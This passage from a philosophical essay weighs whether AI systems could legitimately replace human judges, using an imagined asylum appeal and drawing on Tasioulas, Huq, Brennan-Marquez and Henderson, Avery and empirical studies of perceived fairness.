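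Automating the decision also doesn't remove the discretion. Asylum law protects people whose fear of persecution is well founded, and someone or something has to decide how much danger that means. If the system's designers write down a threshold, they have made a rule, and Fuller's second principle requires them to publish it. If the system instead learns a threshold from thousands of old rulings, perhaps nobody can state it. Appellants would then be judged by a standard that is the same for everyone but unknown to all of them, rather than by one judge's private standard. That is fairer between applicants, but they still aren't governed by announced rules.

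### Complying and conforming

Volokh, Susskind and Sunstein all treat congruence as a match between the law and the decision. Tasioulas thinks it also matters how the match comes about. We often care how an outcome comes about in the rest of life, too. For example, most people want to choose whom they marry, even if they believe a wise parent or a government data analyst would choose better.

He argues that the rule of law mainly serves rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from our desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against doing something, and act on our own conclusion. Clear, stable, public rules let people take the law into account when they reason this way. The asylum seeker can find out what counts as persecution and what evidence a tribunal will want, then use this to decide whether to apply and what painful things to disclose. If the tribunal then applies some other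 standard, it makes a fool of her for reasoning at all. Fuller called departures from the rule of law "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent".

Tasioulas distinguishes between complying with a rule and conforming to it. A driver who stops at a red light because it is red complies with the traffic law, while a driver whose engine happens to die there only conforms to it. Volokh thinks conformity is enough in a judge, and his slogan is "Rule-following is as rule-following does." Tasioulas wants the decider to reach the lawful decision by applying the law.

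This difference can affect results. Suppose a system refuses the woman because files like hers have usually failed. She doesn't qualify, so the refusal conforms to the law. But the next appellant, who does qualify but whose file looks much the same, will also lose. Volokh can answer that enough test cases would expose the fault. Tasioulas therefore needs the difference to matter even when every result is right, and he uses an image from Plato to show why it might.

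In Plato's *Laws*, an Athenian describes two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, rush between patients, prescribe what they have found to work by trial and error, explain nothing and listen to nobody. Doctors who treat free citizens study the causes of disease, talk to the patient and his friends, learn from them, and prescribe only once the patient agrees. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor's method to machine learning, which also finds what works from many earlier cases. Even if both doctors cured the same number of people, the doctor of free citizens would have treated his patient as someone who can understand and take part.

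The analogy only partly fits a court. Unlike a patient, who can refuse the medicine, the asylum seeker cannot refuse the judgment, and she and the tribunal may want different things. The analogy still holds in that the judge should listen to her and explain himself. Tasioulas turns this into three demands, which he calls explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

### What counts as an explanation

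Tasioulas has four worries about the explanations a machine could give the appellant. One is that she may get no explanation, either because the company that made the system keeps its workings secret or because even the engineers do not know why it reached a particular result. She then cannot tell whether the system applied the law.

An explanation may also be correct but useless to her. An account of how millions of numbers combined to produce the decision to refuse her would mean nothing to her or her lawyer.

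Or she may understand the explanation but find that it is the wrong kind. Tasioulas mentions a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. It was usually right, but for a reason unrelated to what makes an animal a wolf. He also describes Lex Machina, a tool that forecasts American patent cases from information such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. An asylum system might similarly base its decisions on the fact that clients of a certain law firm tend to lose. That could truthfully explain why the woman was refused, but it could not justify refusing her, because the law does not make her protection depend on her choice of lawyer.

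Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, thinks this defect is inherent in AI systems. Even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's rulings would do so through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, whereas a valid ruling needs a legal rationale. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law*, reach a similar conclusion from what a state owes its people. They imagine an excellent employment tribunal that decides whether drivers for firms like Uber are employees, and a machine that forecasts the tribunal's rulings very accurately. They argue that giving the forecasts legal force would still be wrong, because a community has to act through officials and institutions that decide for reasons and can show that they did.

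This objection is convincing about forecasting machines. The fact that a tribunal would probably refuse an appeal is no reason to refuse it, and the tribunal itself would never give that as a reason. The objection applies less clearly to a language model that goes through the evidence and applies the legal test in ordinary words, because such a system at least produces the right kind of explanation.

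It still faces the last worry, that the stated reasons may not have brought about the decision. The imagined appeal left this open, and it matters a good deal to Tasioulas. If the system decided to refuse in some other way and then composed a legal justification, he would call the justification "fool's gold", however sound it was. The woman would still not know why she was refused, even though she knew why the law permits it.

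Volokh asks only that an AI judge give good reasons for its result, and does not claim that it could explain why it reached that result. He argues that human judges, too, often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness and not another. They react first and then look for an explanation that will persuade. Tasioulas thinks it is an open question how often judges do this. He adds that sharing a human nature with judges helps us understand their reasoning in a way that we cannot understand a machine's. But that shared nature may also make us too ready to believe a judge who has deceived himself.

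There may be another reason to demand explanations from human judges. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, helping people to challenge them, respecting both parties as agents, and strengthening the decider's authority. Giving reasons achieves much of this by putting pressure on the person deciding. A judge who knows she must write her reasons down takes more time and worries about what her colleagues and the appeal court will think. An explanation that software generates for an affected person puts no such pressure on the software, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that it serves the first three purposes badly. It serves the fourth too well, because a fluent explanation can make a bad decision look authoritative and might lead an asylum seeker with good grounds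 for a further appeal to give up.

This finding is a problem for Volokh, who would select AI judges for their persuasiveness. His panel of experts offers some protection because experts are harder to fool than a frightened appellant, but they would still be choosing the system most likely to convince her, whether or not it was right. The finding is less of a problem for a system that works out its reasons before reaching a result, if those reasons shape the result.

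Stern challenges Tasioulas with the example of juries, whose secrecy Tamez and Symons also had to explain. The public accepts jury verdicts even though they come without reasons. She therefore suggests that automated judgment may trouble people because it lacks any human and moral framework, not because it lacks an explanation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that deliberation among jurors serves some of the same purposes as written reasons do elsewhere. Even so, juries show that a legal system can respect people without explaining every decision to them. If human judgment is indispensable, the demand for explanations is probably not the only reason.

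### Who stands behind the refusal

Engineers might one day address all four worries. They could even use an older kind of AI, whose rules a person can read in plain language. Tasioulas thinks the appellant would still lack answerability, which requires someone to take responsibility for this particular decision and owe her the reasons for it.

Tasioulas finds three commitments in a human judge's ruling. The judge commits himself to the law as a standard that gives him and the parties reasons to act, to deciding in accordance with it, and to the view that it requires this result in this case. The parties can hold him to these commitments because he could have weighed the matter and declined to make any of them. Tasioulas denies that the idea of commitment applies to AI as we know it, though whether a future system could have the necessary autonomy is a separate question.

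Tasioulas argues that answerability has value even for people who think the judge got it wrong. A litigant who expects to lose may still want her day in court. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas sees some wisdom in the offenders' view, but their preference is weak evidence that people value answerability. A guilty man may want a human judge because a human might err in his favour or feel sorry for him. To find out whether people value answerability itself, a researcher would have to offer them a human and a machine that were equally lenient.

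One could reply, as with Susienka's argument, that the legislators, officials and engineers behind the machine can answer for it. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point", but he thinks it describes a different kind of responsibility. Those people answer to everyone the system affects, as a group, for having set it up, whereas the judge answers to this woman for refusing her. Sparks and Jayaram are enthusiastic about automation, but they also see this loss of personal responsibility. The further the designers are from a decision, the more easily they can say that they could not have foreseen it. Sparks and Jayaram compare the experience to dealing with a clerk who has no discretion, where you can complain about the decision but have nobody to blame for it.

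A state might try to put a person back into the decision by having an official sign whatever the machine writes. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to do something close to this for disputed unemployment claims. A generative AI tool would recommend a ruling based on the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee would review and sign it. The state hoped this would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the ruling, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. Because agreeing would be so much easier than disagreeing, a signature would be poor evidence that the referee had personally judged the claim.

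Stern calls the wider pattern "technology creep". She cites reports from China that courts have used a platform in more than 15,000 cases to draft judgments for judges to review and sign. Courts call such tools supportive, so they can truthfully say that no machine decides anything. But Stern doubts that anyone can be sure a ruling followed the announced law if nobody knows what standards the tool applied when drafting it.

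The tribunal's president could perhaps answer for any refusal that an appellant questioned, but to do so properly he would have to read her file and decide whether the refusal was right, and then a human being would have decided her case. Otherwise, he could tell her only that the system is reliable in general, not whether it decided her case correctly. Tasioulas seems right that nobody can answer personally for a decision without doing the judge's work. He has not shown, and doesn't claim to have shown, that every binding decision needs such an answer.

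### Being heard

Tasioulas's last demand is reciprocity, which concerns the relationship that law creates between officials and everyone else. Both reason from the same rules. Citizens plan their conduct around the rules and expect officials to apply them, and officials apply them to people they believe can follow them. In a trial, for example, each side argues about what the law requires and the judge has to respond. Tasioulas thinks this relationship has value even when the citizen or the official gets the law wrong, and that it cannot exist with a judge that does not reason as we do.

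He describes it at two levels: human beings as such try to act on good reasons, and members of a political community govern themselves under laws they share. The asylum seeker belongs only to the first level, since she is asking to join the community whose law the tribunal applies. Any argument for human judges that depends on shared citizenship therefore leaves her out, including arguments that a judge should be someone who might one day be in the citizen's position.

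Tasioulas discusses only what congruence requires, and refers to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron for the procedures that Fuller's list omits. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), Waldron argues that the rule of law also requires a hearing before an impartial tribunal, where people can present evidence, question witnesses, argue about what the law means and receive reasons that respond to what they said. He says that applying a rule to a human being is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has her own view of the matter.

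The woman's claim to a hearing is much stronger on this account than on Fuller's eight principles alone, which a tribunal could satisfy by reading her file correctly without meeting her. But the account doesn't clearly require a human judge. A language model can question her and answer each of her arguments, perhaps more patiently than a judge with thirty appeals to hear that week. Waldron's defender can exclude the machine only by arguing that attending to her point of view takes more than responding correctly to what she says, and procedure alone does not establish that.

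### Doubts about a right to a human decision

Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision* (2026). The most thorough sceptic of such a right is the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers whether it can be justified by accuracy, people's wish to take part, the quality of the state's reasoning or the wider effects of automation, and concludes that none of these supports it in general.

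Huq questions the assumption that people keep more of their dignity before a human decision-maker than before a machine. In a busy court or welfare office, an official may judge someone in minutes, discuss her failings in public and perhaps take a dislike to her. Some people would find it less humiliating to face a machine that does not judge them personally. This is plausible in asylum cases, where an appellant may have to describe rape or torture to a stranger. Others would find it worse to tell such things to a machine. Huq claims only that nobody should assume the answer without evidence, which seems fair.

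He equally doubts that taking part is valuable for its own sake. American law allows a defendant to speak entirely through a lawyer, which suggests to him that it protects her choice of representative more than her personal involvement. Criminal procedure may baffle an untrained defendant as much as any algorithm would. The wish to deal with a human being might also be a habit that our children will not share. He does not think the hope of mercy strengthens the case for human decision-makers, because nobody has a right to mercy.

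Huq takes more seriously the possibility that a person will notice what the machine missed. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious official looked into it. But an official who can correct the machine's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. When the US Supreme Court stopped treating federal sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate. Huq would therefore give people an enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a properly tested and corrected tool. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes his lesson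 to be that we should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, also treat the choice as a practical comparison between "human algorithms or digital ones".

The comparison is easier to make for probation than for asylum. If a tool predicts that a man will reoffend and he doesn't, somebody can record the error. When a tribunal sends a woman home because it thinks her fear is unfounded, the state may never learn what happened to her. Testers would therefore have to check an asylum tool largely against earlier rulings, and *Refugee Roulette* shows how unreliable those can be. Huq limits his argument to high-volume decisions for which good historical data exist. But this difficulty does not favour human judges, because nobody can measure their error rate either.

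Huq also admits that he has no complete answer to the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if it lets her take part as a responsible equal. Huq says he does not find this compelling, but he does not pursue the point. Most of his evidence concerns how well different deciders perform, while Allan's claim, like Tasioulas's, is about what the state owes people however well it performs. Huq weakens the case for human deciders that rests on being heard, and much of the case that rests on explanation, by showing that human institutions often fail to provide either. He weakens the case from answerability less, because a tired judge may be as hard to understand as a machine but is still someone who made the decision and can be held to account for it.

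### How much the procedure is worth

Tasioulas anticipates the complaint that he has compared real machines with ideal judges. He replies that human judging has value because explanation, answerability and reciprocity are always possible in it, so people can reasonably hope for them. That is true of a decent judge who has a bad day, but it offers little reassurance to someone with a strong claim whom the clerk has assigned to the 5% judge in Miami. Tasioulas accepts that a good procedure can lose value, perhaps all of it, when its decisions systematically depart from the law.

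Tasioulas states that considerations of process cannot by themselves show that machines may never replace judges, and he expects the right answer to differ from one area of law to another. A driver with a parking fine loses little if nobody takes personal responsibility for it. In asylum cases, both the outcome and the process matter more, because a wrong refusal can lead to the applicant's death and even a correct one upends the applicant's life.

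The two sides also matter to different people. Accuracy matters most to an appellant who qualifies for asylum. It doesn't help the woman in the imagined appeal, because every decider who follows the law will refuse her. The most the tribunal can still offer her may be a judge who answers to her for the refusal. But the state has to set up one tribunal for both appellants before it knows which of them qualifies.

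## Being judged by an equal, and governing ourselves

A human judge can answer to the asylum seeker for refusing her appeal. Some writers think his relation to her and to the country also matters. They argue that nobody should judge others without being liable to judgment himself, or that a free people must make and apply its own law. Neither argument relies on judges being good at their job, so showing that a machine makes fewer mistakes would not be enough to refute either one.

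### Trading places

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect objections based on machines' mistakes to lose force over time, and they look for a stronger defence of human judgment in democratic equality. They argue that decision-makers in a democracy should themselves be open to the impact of such decisions, and that the judge and the judged should always be able, in a meaningful sense, to swap roles.

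Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a man of theft could later be accused of theft herself and tried by twelve people like her. She therefore judges with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict comes from the defendant's equals. They think this explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they do not claim that people invented juries for this reason. They would accept robot judges once the legal system also has robot defendants.

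The principle explains why a ruler who can punish but whom nobody can punish seems to stand above everyone else, even if all his verdicts are fair. But it is hard to state the principle without disqualifying human judges we already accept. A judge of eighty can sentence a man of twenty to forty years in prison, which the judge could never serve. A male judge can try a woman for an offence that only a pregnant woman can commit. Both judges are disqualified if a judge must be able to face the same penalty for the same act, but they qualify if a judge only has to live under the same legal system and be liable to trial for something.

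The asylum judge is a harder case, even on the looser version. The state can prosecute him for fraud, but as a citizen he will never have to ask its tribunal for protection. He can trade places with the appellant only by imagining that he had been born where she was. That may be what "there but for the grace of god" means to most people who say it. On this reading, the judge's legal liability no longer matters. He shares the appellant's vulnerability, since war or persecution could have ruined his life too. Susienka also thinks moral judgment needs this shared vulnerability. A defender of human judges must then show that a legitimate ruling requires this vulnerability, which is step 2 of the four-step argument again.

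Foreign judges raise a different difficulty for role reversal. Bosnia's constitution reserves three of the nine seats on its constitutional court for foreigners, who cannot come from a neighbouring state. They rule on the rights of Bosnians and then go home to countries where their rulings have no force. Bosnian Serb politicians have long wanted them removed, but it would be odd to object that these judges are unlikely ever to be defendants in Bosnia. A defender of role reversal could reply that they are subject to judgment somewhere. But the principle would then be about human beings in general, and would lose the connection with democracy that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson gave it.

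When one bank sues another over a contract, the judge cannot trade places with either side, because no human being can become a bank. The principle does not seem to cover such cases, so it gives no reason to keep machines out of them. A tenant who sues a corporate landlord is a mixed case, because only the tenant could ask for a judge who is her equal, but the same court has to serve both sides.

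Lawmakers might also try to make the AI system itself liable, by letting a court cut its computing budget or delete it for misconduct. The system would then formally be subject to judgment like anyone else. But if it does not matter to the system whether it continues to exist, deleting it is no more a punishment than scrapping a car. The legal scholar Joshua Davis holds that those who judge others must be subject to the law, and that the law "applies only to conscious actors capable of moral agency". Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, quotes him with some sympathy. Davis's second claim is too strong, because the law also applies to companies, which are not conscious. He needs the narrower claim that only a conscious being can suffer under the law as a defendant does.

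If a future machine really dreaded deletion, it would be closer to the defendant's equal, but it would also have wants and fears of its own. Sparks and Jayaram prefer machines to officials because a machine has no will that people must defer to. A machine that met the test of role reversal would probably lose this advantage.

### What trading places is for

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that democracy needs role reversal as long as judges are human. But he treats it as a formal ideal that serves further ends, and thinks AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. One such end might be to discourage harsh laws. If a machine applied the criminal law to everyone, the legislators who wrote that law and the engineers who built the machine would still be subject to it. That might restrain them as much as the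 prospect of trading places restrains a judge. This restraint would not help the asylum seeker, since neither the legislators nor the engineers expect to need asylum in their own country.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects AI judges because they lack proper legal rationales, but he argues that role reversal cannot rule them out by itself.

Mercy may be an end that is harder to secure by other means. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. They draw on a tradition that runs from the early Greek philosopher Anaximander through Aristotle to the Roman Stoic Seneca. According to UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez gave a lecture in February 2026 in which he distinguished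 justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is undeserved and which legal rules can never fully explain. The law school's summary describes mercy only as "far harder to automate", which is weaker than the paper's claim that automating it is impossible.

The stronger claim has some merit, because mercy seems to require someone who could justly have refused it but was moved to grant it. A programmer can write a rule that shortens sentences for parents of young children, but then every such parent is entitled to the reduction, and it is no longer mercy. Shortening sentences at random wouldn't be mercy either, since the program would only be running a lottery.

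Mercy is also the only thing that could help the woman in the imagined appeal, because she does not qualify for asylum. But as Huq points out, nobody has a right to mercy, so she can't complain that a machine wronged her by withholding it. People other than the judge can also grant mercy. Presidents pardon people whom the courts have properly convicted, and in many countries a minister can let a failed asylum seeker stay on humanitarian grounds. A state could therefore keep a human role without a human judge, by having a machine decide appeals and a person hear pleas for mercy afterwards. This would also make it easier to see who gets mercy, because mercy mixed into ordinary rulings can look very like the refugee roulette in Miami.

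### Ruling and being ruled

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that role reversal makes judgment a form of self-rule. The connection goes back to Aristotle, who thought a good citizen must have the knowledge and ability "requisite for ruling as well as for being ruled". Avery quotes him to support the broader idea that law is something people do together.

Avery, who teaches law and psychology at the University of Miami, divides the problems of AI in law into easy and hard ones. He calls bias, inaccuracy and secrecy "easy" because we can at least imagine solutions. The hard problem is whether law that AI wrote or substantially shaped could be as legitimate as human law, even if AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. Many of the scholars he surveys doubt it because they think deliberation between people is part of what law is, not only a way to get good laws. The German philosopher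 Jürgen Habermas, for example, held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale applied this idea to automation in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019). Avery summarises him as saying that due process means one person hears another and must respond to her arguments in good faith. Automation might reduce errors and still make the law lose its legitimacy.

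Much of this repeats the demand for a hearing and for answerability. Pasquale's view adds that the judge and the litigant take part in a shared practice of working out what the law means. Forrest, who spoke alongside Pasquale, said that artificial intelligence "is of us, but not actually us", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet*.

Asylum law shows why such a practice might matter. The Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution because they belong to a "particular social group", but its drafters did not define the phrase. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the appeals of two women who had fled their husbands and decided that women in Pakistan could be such a group. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas like justice and democracy "essentially contested", by which he meant that people keep their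 meaning alive by arguing about it. Avery fears that AI would produce legal texts without joining in that argument.

A language model could have proposed the same reading of the Convention, so the objection must be that an outsider would be changing the community's law, rather than that machines lack imagination. This objection is serious where the law is unsettled, though the judges of the House of Lords were unelected, and British citizens had little more say in their ruling than they would have had in a machine's. It is much weaker where the law is clear. In the imagined appeal, the machine applies settled law, without changing it, to a woman who plainly does not meet its requirements.

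Drawing on the philosopher Julian Jonker, Avery also worries that AI drafting tools could remove the need for legislators to bargain and build coalitions, so that a bill might be well written without anyone having been persuaded of it. He cites experiments by Adriana Salatino and colleagues (2025) in which people tended to defer to AI on morally complex decisions and felt less responsible for the result. If judges do the same, keeping them in office may preserve less deliberation than it seems to.

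The argument from self-government, like other arguments from shared citizenship, leaves out the asylum seeker. Habermas's principle includes her because it covers everyone a norm might affect, but it is a test for norms, not for who should apply them. Fuller's account of trials applies to her more directly. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, recall his view that a trial is distinguished by how the affected person takes part, which is by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour. She can do that without a vote. They add that if machines cannot respond to reasons, a trial before a machine is a contradiction in terms. But if a machine can respond to reasons, Fuller's account gives her no grounds to object to it.

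### Where the chain of authority ends

A self-governing people must delegate authority because citizens cannot decide every case themselves. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains how German constitutional law traces an official's authority back to the people. An official who interferes with someone's freedom or property needs a statute that permits it. The official's appointment must also derive from the voters, through parliament and the government. Engel calls the first requirement substantive legitimacy and the second personal legitimacy. German law allows some exceptions, such as private bodies that exercise public powers because of their expertise, but each one needs an explicit justification.

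Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that the chain must start with human beings. They disagree about whether the last link, which decides the particular case, must also be human. Engel mentions traffic lights, which already seem to be a last link of this kind that isn't human. They replaced police officers long ago, and nobody thinks this usurps the authority of parliament.

A traffic light is arguably not a link in the chain of authorisation, because it only carries out the transport authority's decision about when drivers must stop. The same might be true of an AI system that applied a rule its designers had written down. But if the system has learned its threshold of danger from old rulings, the chain breaks, because part of the standard that settles the appeal was not set by anyone the people authorised.

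Some of it may have come from a technology company. Engel and his colleagues gave moral dilemmas to four language models (Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral). In one dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. All four models chose to divert it more often than human participants did. In two others, saving five people requires pushing a heavy man off a bridge or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise survive. Claude was very hesitant to do either, whereas the other three readily sacrificed one life for many. The researchers then told the models which moral theory to follow. Gemini adapted well and Mistral somewhat, but Llama hardly changed, and the researchers had difficulty getting Claude to reason as a utilitarian.

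Newer models may follow such instructions better, and asylum appeals differ from trolley problems. But the experiment shows that a legislature might authorise a system to apply its law and get some of the manufacturer's values as well. Engel adds that all the serious competitors except Mistral are American or Chinese. Stone and Mittelstadt describe a related problem with COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. When courts began to rely on it, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who went to jail, although nobody had given the company that authority. They argue that each new relation of power like this needs its own justification, even if the court's power was already legitimate.

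Human judges also bring undisclosed convictions to the bench, but somebody appointed each of them by name, and a state can remove one without replacing the rest. Judicial independence exists to prevent the state from controlling them. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* identifies the greater long-term danger as a shift of power towards AI that could threaten this independence and the separation of powers. A government that wants harsher asylum rulings has to win over or replace human judges one at a time, but if it controls the software that makes the rulings, it may only need to update it.

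Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, insist on a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human being must remain answerable, however capable machines become. They argue that accountability is part of governing itself, so technical skill cannot replace it. They also doubt that a human's formal presence is enough to provide accountability. They do not claim that AI lacks judgment, which they regard as an unresolved question. Yet they think a state fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would serve people materially better.

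This requirement is plausible, but it concerns the arrangements around a decision. A minister might satisfy it without reading the appellant's file if she could explain the tribunal's standards, suspend the system and lose her job over its failures. The requirement supports having a human judge in every case only if we add Tasioulas's further claim that someone must answer for each ruling to the person it affects.

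### Could citizens authorise a machine?

Legal positivists hold that whether something is law depends on social facts, such as whether the right body enacted it in the right way, and not on its moral merits. Avery considers their likely objection that if a legislature validly gives an AI system the power to decide appeals, the system's rulings are law, whatever it is like inside. He answers that this objection concerns validity in the abstract and leaves out the practices that make law legitimate "in the eyes of those it governs".

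The positivist is right that the machine's refusal can legally bind the asylum seeker even though a machine issued it, and a bailiff who ignored it would be breaking the law. But positivists themselves usually stress that a valid law can be wicked, so they cannot infer from the validity of the machine's rulings that its power is morally legitimate. Avery's answer also has a gap, because people can regard a power as legitimate when it isn't.

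A better defence of the machine appeals to the moral value of democratic authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt first consider consent but reject it for high-stakes decisions, because consent must be voluntary and an appellant who can go to only one tribunal has no reasonable alternative. They are more hopeful about democracy, which gives each citizen equal influence over common decisions and so answers the complaint that some people rule others. On this view, citizens who voted for an AI tribunal after a fair debate would be governing themselves, just as they are when they adopt a constitution with foreign judges. A rule that let them choose any kind of judge except a machine would restrict their self-government, even if it was meant to protect it.

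There are limits to what such a vote could do. John Stuart Mill argued that a person cannot use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified leaving the choice to him. Similarly, a people that voted to hand over judicial power permanently would lose its control over that power, whereas a vote to try an AI tribunal for five years would not have that effect. Given Susienka's worry about lost skills, the state would have to keep training judges so that the trial could be reversed. The legislature would also have to authorise the specific standards that the system applies, including those its makers built in, and not just "AI".

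A majority can give up only what belongs to it, so citizens can decide to do without human judges if a human judge is something they owe to themselves as a self-governing people. But if a human judge is owed to each person who comes before a court, as Susienka and Tasioulas suggest, a vote can't settle the matter, just as it couldn't settle whether to hear defendants at all. The asylum seeker has no vote in any case. She can be told that the tribunal has power in the country because its citizens authorised it, but the same would be true of a human tribunal. Self-government therefore gives citizens a reason to hesitate before they authorise a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine they had properly authorised would wrong her.

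### What the experiments measure

Researchers have begun to test how people react to machine judges. Their results are evidence about public acceptance, which Engel calls descriptive legitimacy. Acceptance matters in practice, since people obey the law partly because they think it is fair. But without a moral premise, a survey cannot support the claim that a tribunal is entitled to its power.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran the best-known early experiments, with a large sample of Americans. Participants read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the basis of the decision. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, which the researchers call the "human–AI fairness gap". But a hearing raised the ratings of both the human and the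 algorithm, and an intelligible decision also raised the algorithm's ratings. An algorithm that gave a hearing and an intelligible decision could seem as fair as a human judge who gave neither.

Participants' beliefs about how accurate and thorough the decider was explained more of the gap than their beliefs about whether the litigant had a voice or the decider understood her position, though Chen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. If it is right, the public preferred human judges in 2022 mostly because it believed they were more accurate and thorough, and better machines could change that belief. The analysis offers little support for the idea that people object to machines because a machine is not their equal, although the researchers did not ask about equality directly.

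Avery's own experiments had a more worrying result. Participants read a ruling on what a statute allowed people to do in a public park. In one version the court worked alone, in another it used AI for research, and in a third AI did the research and wrote the opinion, and the court then approved it. The text was identical each time. People gave the AI-written opinion less moral authority, thought it less able to shape moral beliefs, and saw it as a weaker sign of what society approves. Using AI only for research had a smaller effect of the same kind. Avery found a similar pattern for statutes when he repeated the experiment with a legislature. He reports the direction of these effects in the 2026 essay but not their size, and warns that the studies are few and their samples modest.

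He thinks the results suggest that human authorship is part of what makes law seem legitimate. To support the stronger idea that machine-made law may not fully be law, he imagines an apple that looks and tastes right but that nobody senses is food. He thinks we would have to conclude that it was not an apple. But most people would surely test the apple first and, if it was nourishing, wonder why their own reactions had changed. Reactions to AI may change too. Stone and Mittelstadt note that people become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of daily life, and that automated systems can look more objective than they are. People could therefore come to respect machine rulings more even if the rulings had not improved.

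The newest experiments concern judges who use AI but keep the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated rulings on bail, criminal sentences and arbitration claims. Sometimes a person decided alone, sometimes an algorithm did, and sometimes a person decided after checking an algorithm's recommendation. An earlier version of the study, described in NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief. The published study found that adding a human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap between human and algorithmic judges, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues,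 2026) likewise found that people rated AI judges as less fair, both in their procedure and in how they treated the parties, but saw AI-assisted human judges much as they saw human judges alone.

These findings appear to conflict with Avery's, since a human court made the final decision in all three of his versions and the ruling still had somewhat less authority when AI was involved. The studies may be measuring different things. Someone can think a procedure was fair to the parties and still feel less morally bound by an opinion that a machine wrote. Until researchers ask the same people both sets of questions, Avery's results are weak evidence that AI assistance damages courts, and the two newer studies are fairly good evidence that people see assisted judges as fair.

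The result about minimal scrutiny is a problem for anyone who cites public opinion in favour of human judges. On the accounts of Susienka, Tasioulas, and Engin and colleagues, a judge who barely looks at a machine's recommendation provides almost none of what makes a human judge valuable. Yet adding such a judge was enough to close the gap in perceived fairness. A government could therefore make an automated tribunal more popular by paying officials to glance at the rulings and sign them. Participants in these studies were also evaluating decisions about other people, and none had just lost an appeal on which their own safety depended.

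Engel and his co-authors tested more directly whether people value having a say for its own sake. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed a 30% tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten, chosen so that most participants would like some and dislike others. By default, chance picked the recipient, but participants could pay for a system that gave them some influence over the choice. They paid more for systems that gave them more influence, and evaded less tax when they had it. Most also expected, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants had wanted influence mainly as a way to get the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for its own sake.

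## Which human characteristic carries the argument

Step 3 of the four-step argument is that human beings have the characteristics a legitimate decider needs and that machines lack them. Its defenders disagree about which characteristics these are. Tasioulas stresses the ability to commit oneself to a ruling, while Susienka mentions self-consciousness, emotions and shared vulnerability. Many people would say more simply that a judge should be one of us. The choice matters because some human beings lack some of these characteristics, and engineers may one day build some of them into machines.

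### Whom the law protects and who may judge

Suppose the woman appealing against a refusal of asylum has brought her baby son and her mother, who has advanced dementia, and the tribunal must decide all three cases. It has to take the baby and the grandmother as seriously as it takes her, so whatever entitles people to be taken this seriously must be something all three have. But nobody would appoint the baby or the grandmother to the tribunal, because judging takes abilities that only some human beings have. Irreplaceability of role requires only that some humans have these abilities and no machine does.

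People who argue about what makes humans special often confuse the question of who has rights with the question of who may be a judge. Critics point out that any ability impressive enough to separate humans from machines will also exclude some humans. This is a serious problem for a theory of who has rights, because it could deny rights to babies, but it isn't a problem for a theory of who may be a judge. Similarly, a person's ability to suffer may explain why the law must protect her without telling us who should hear her case.

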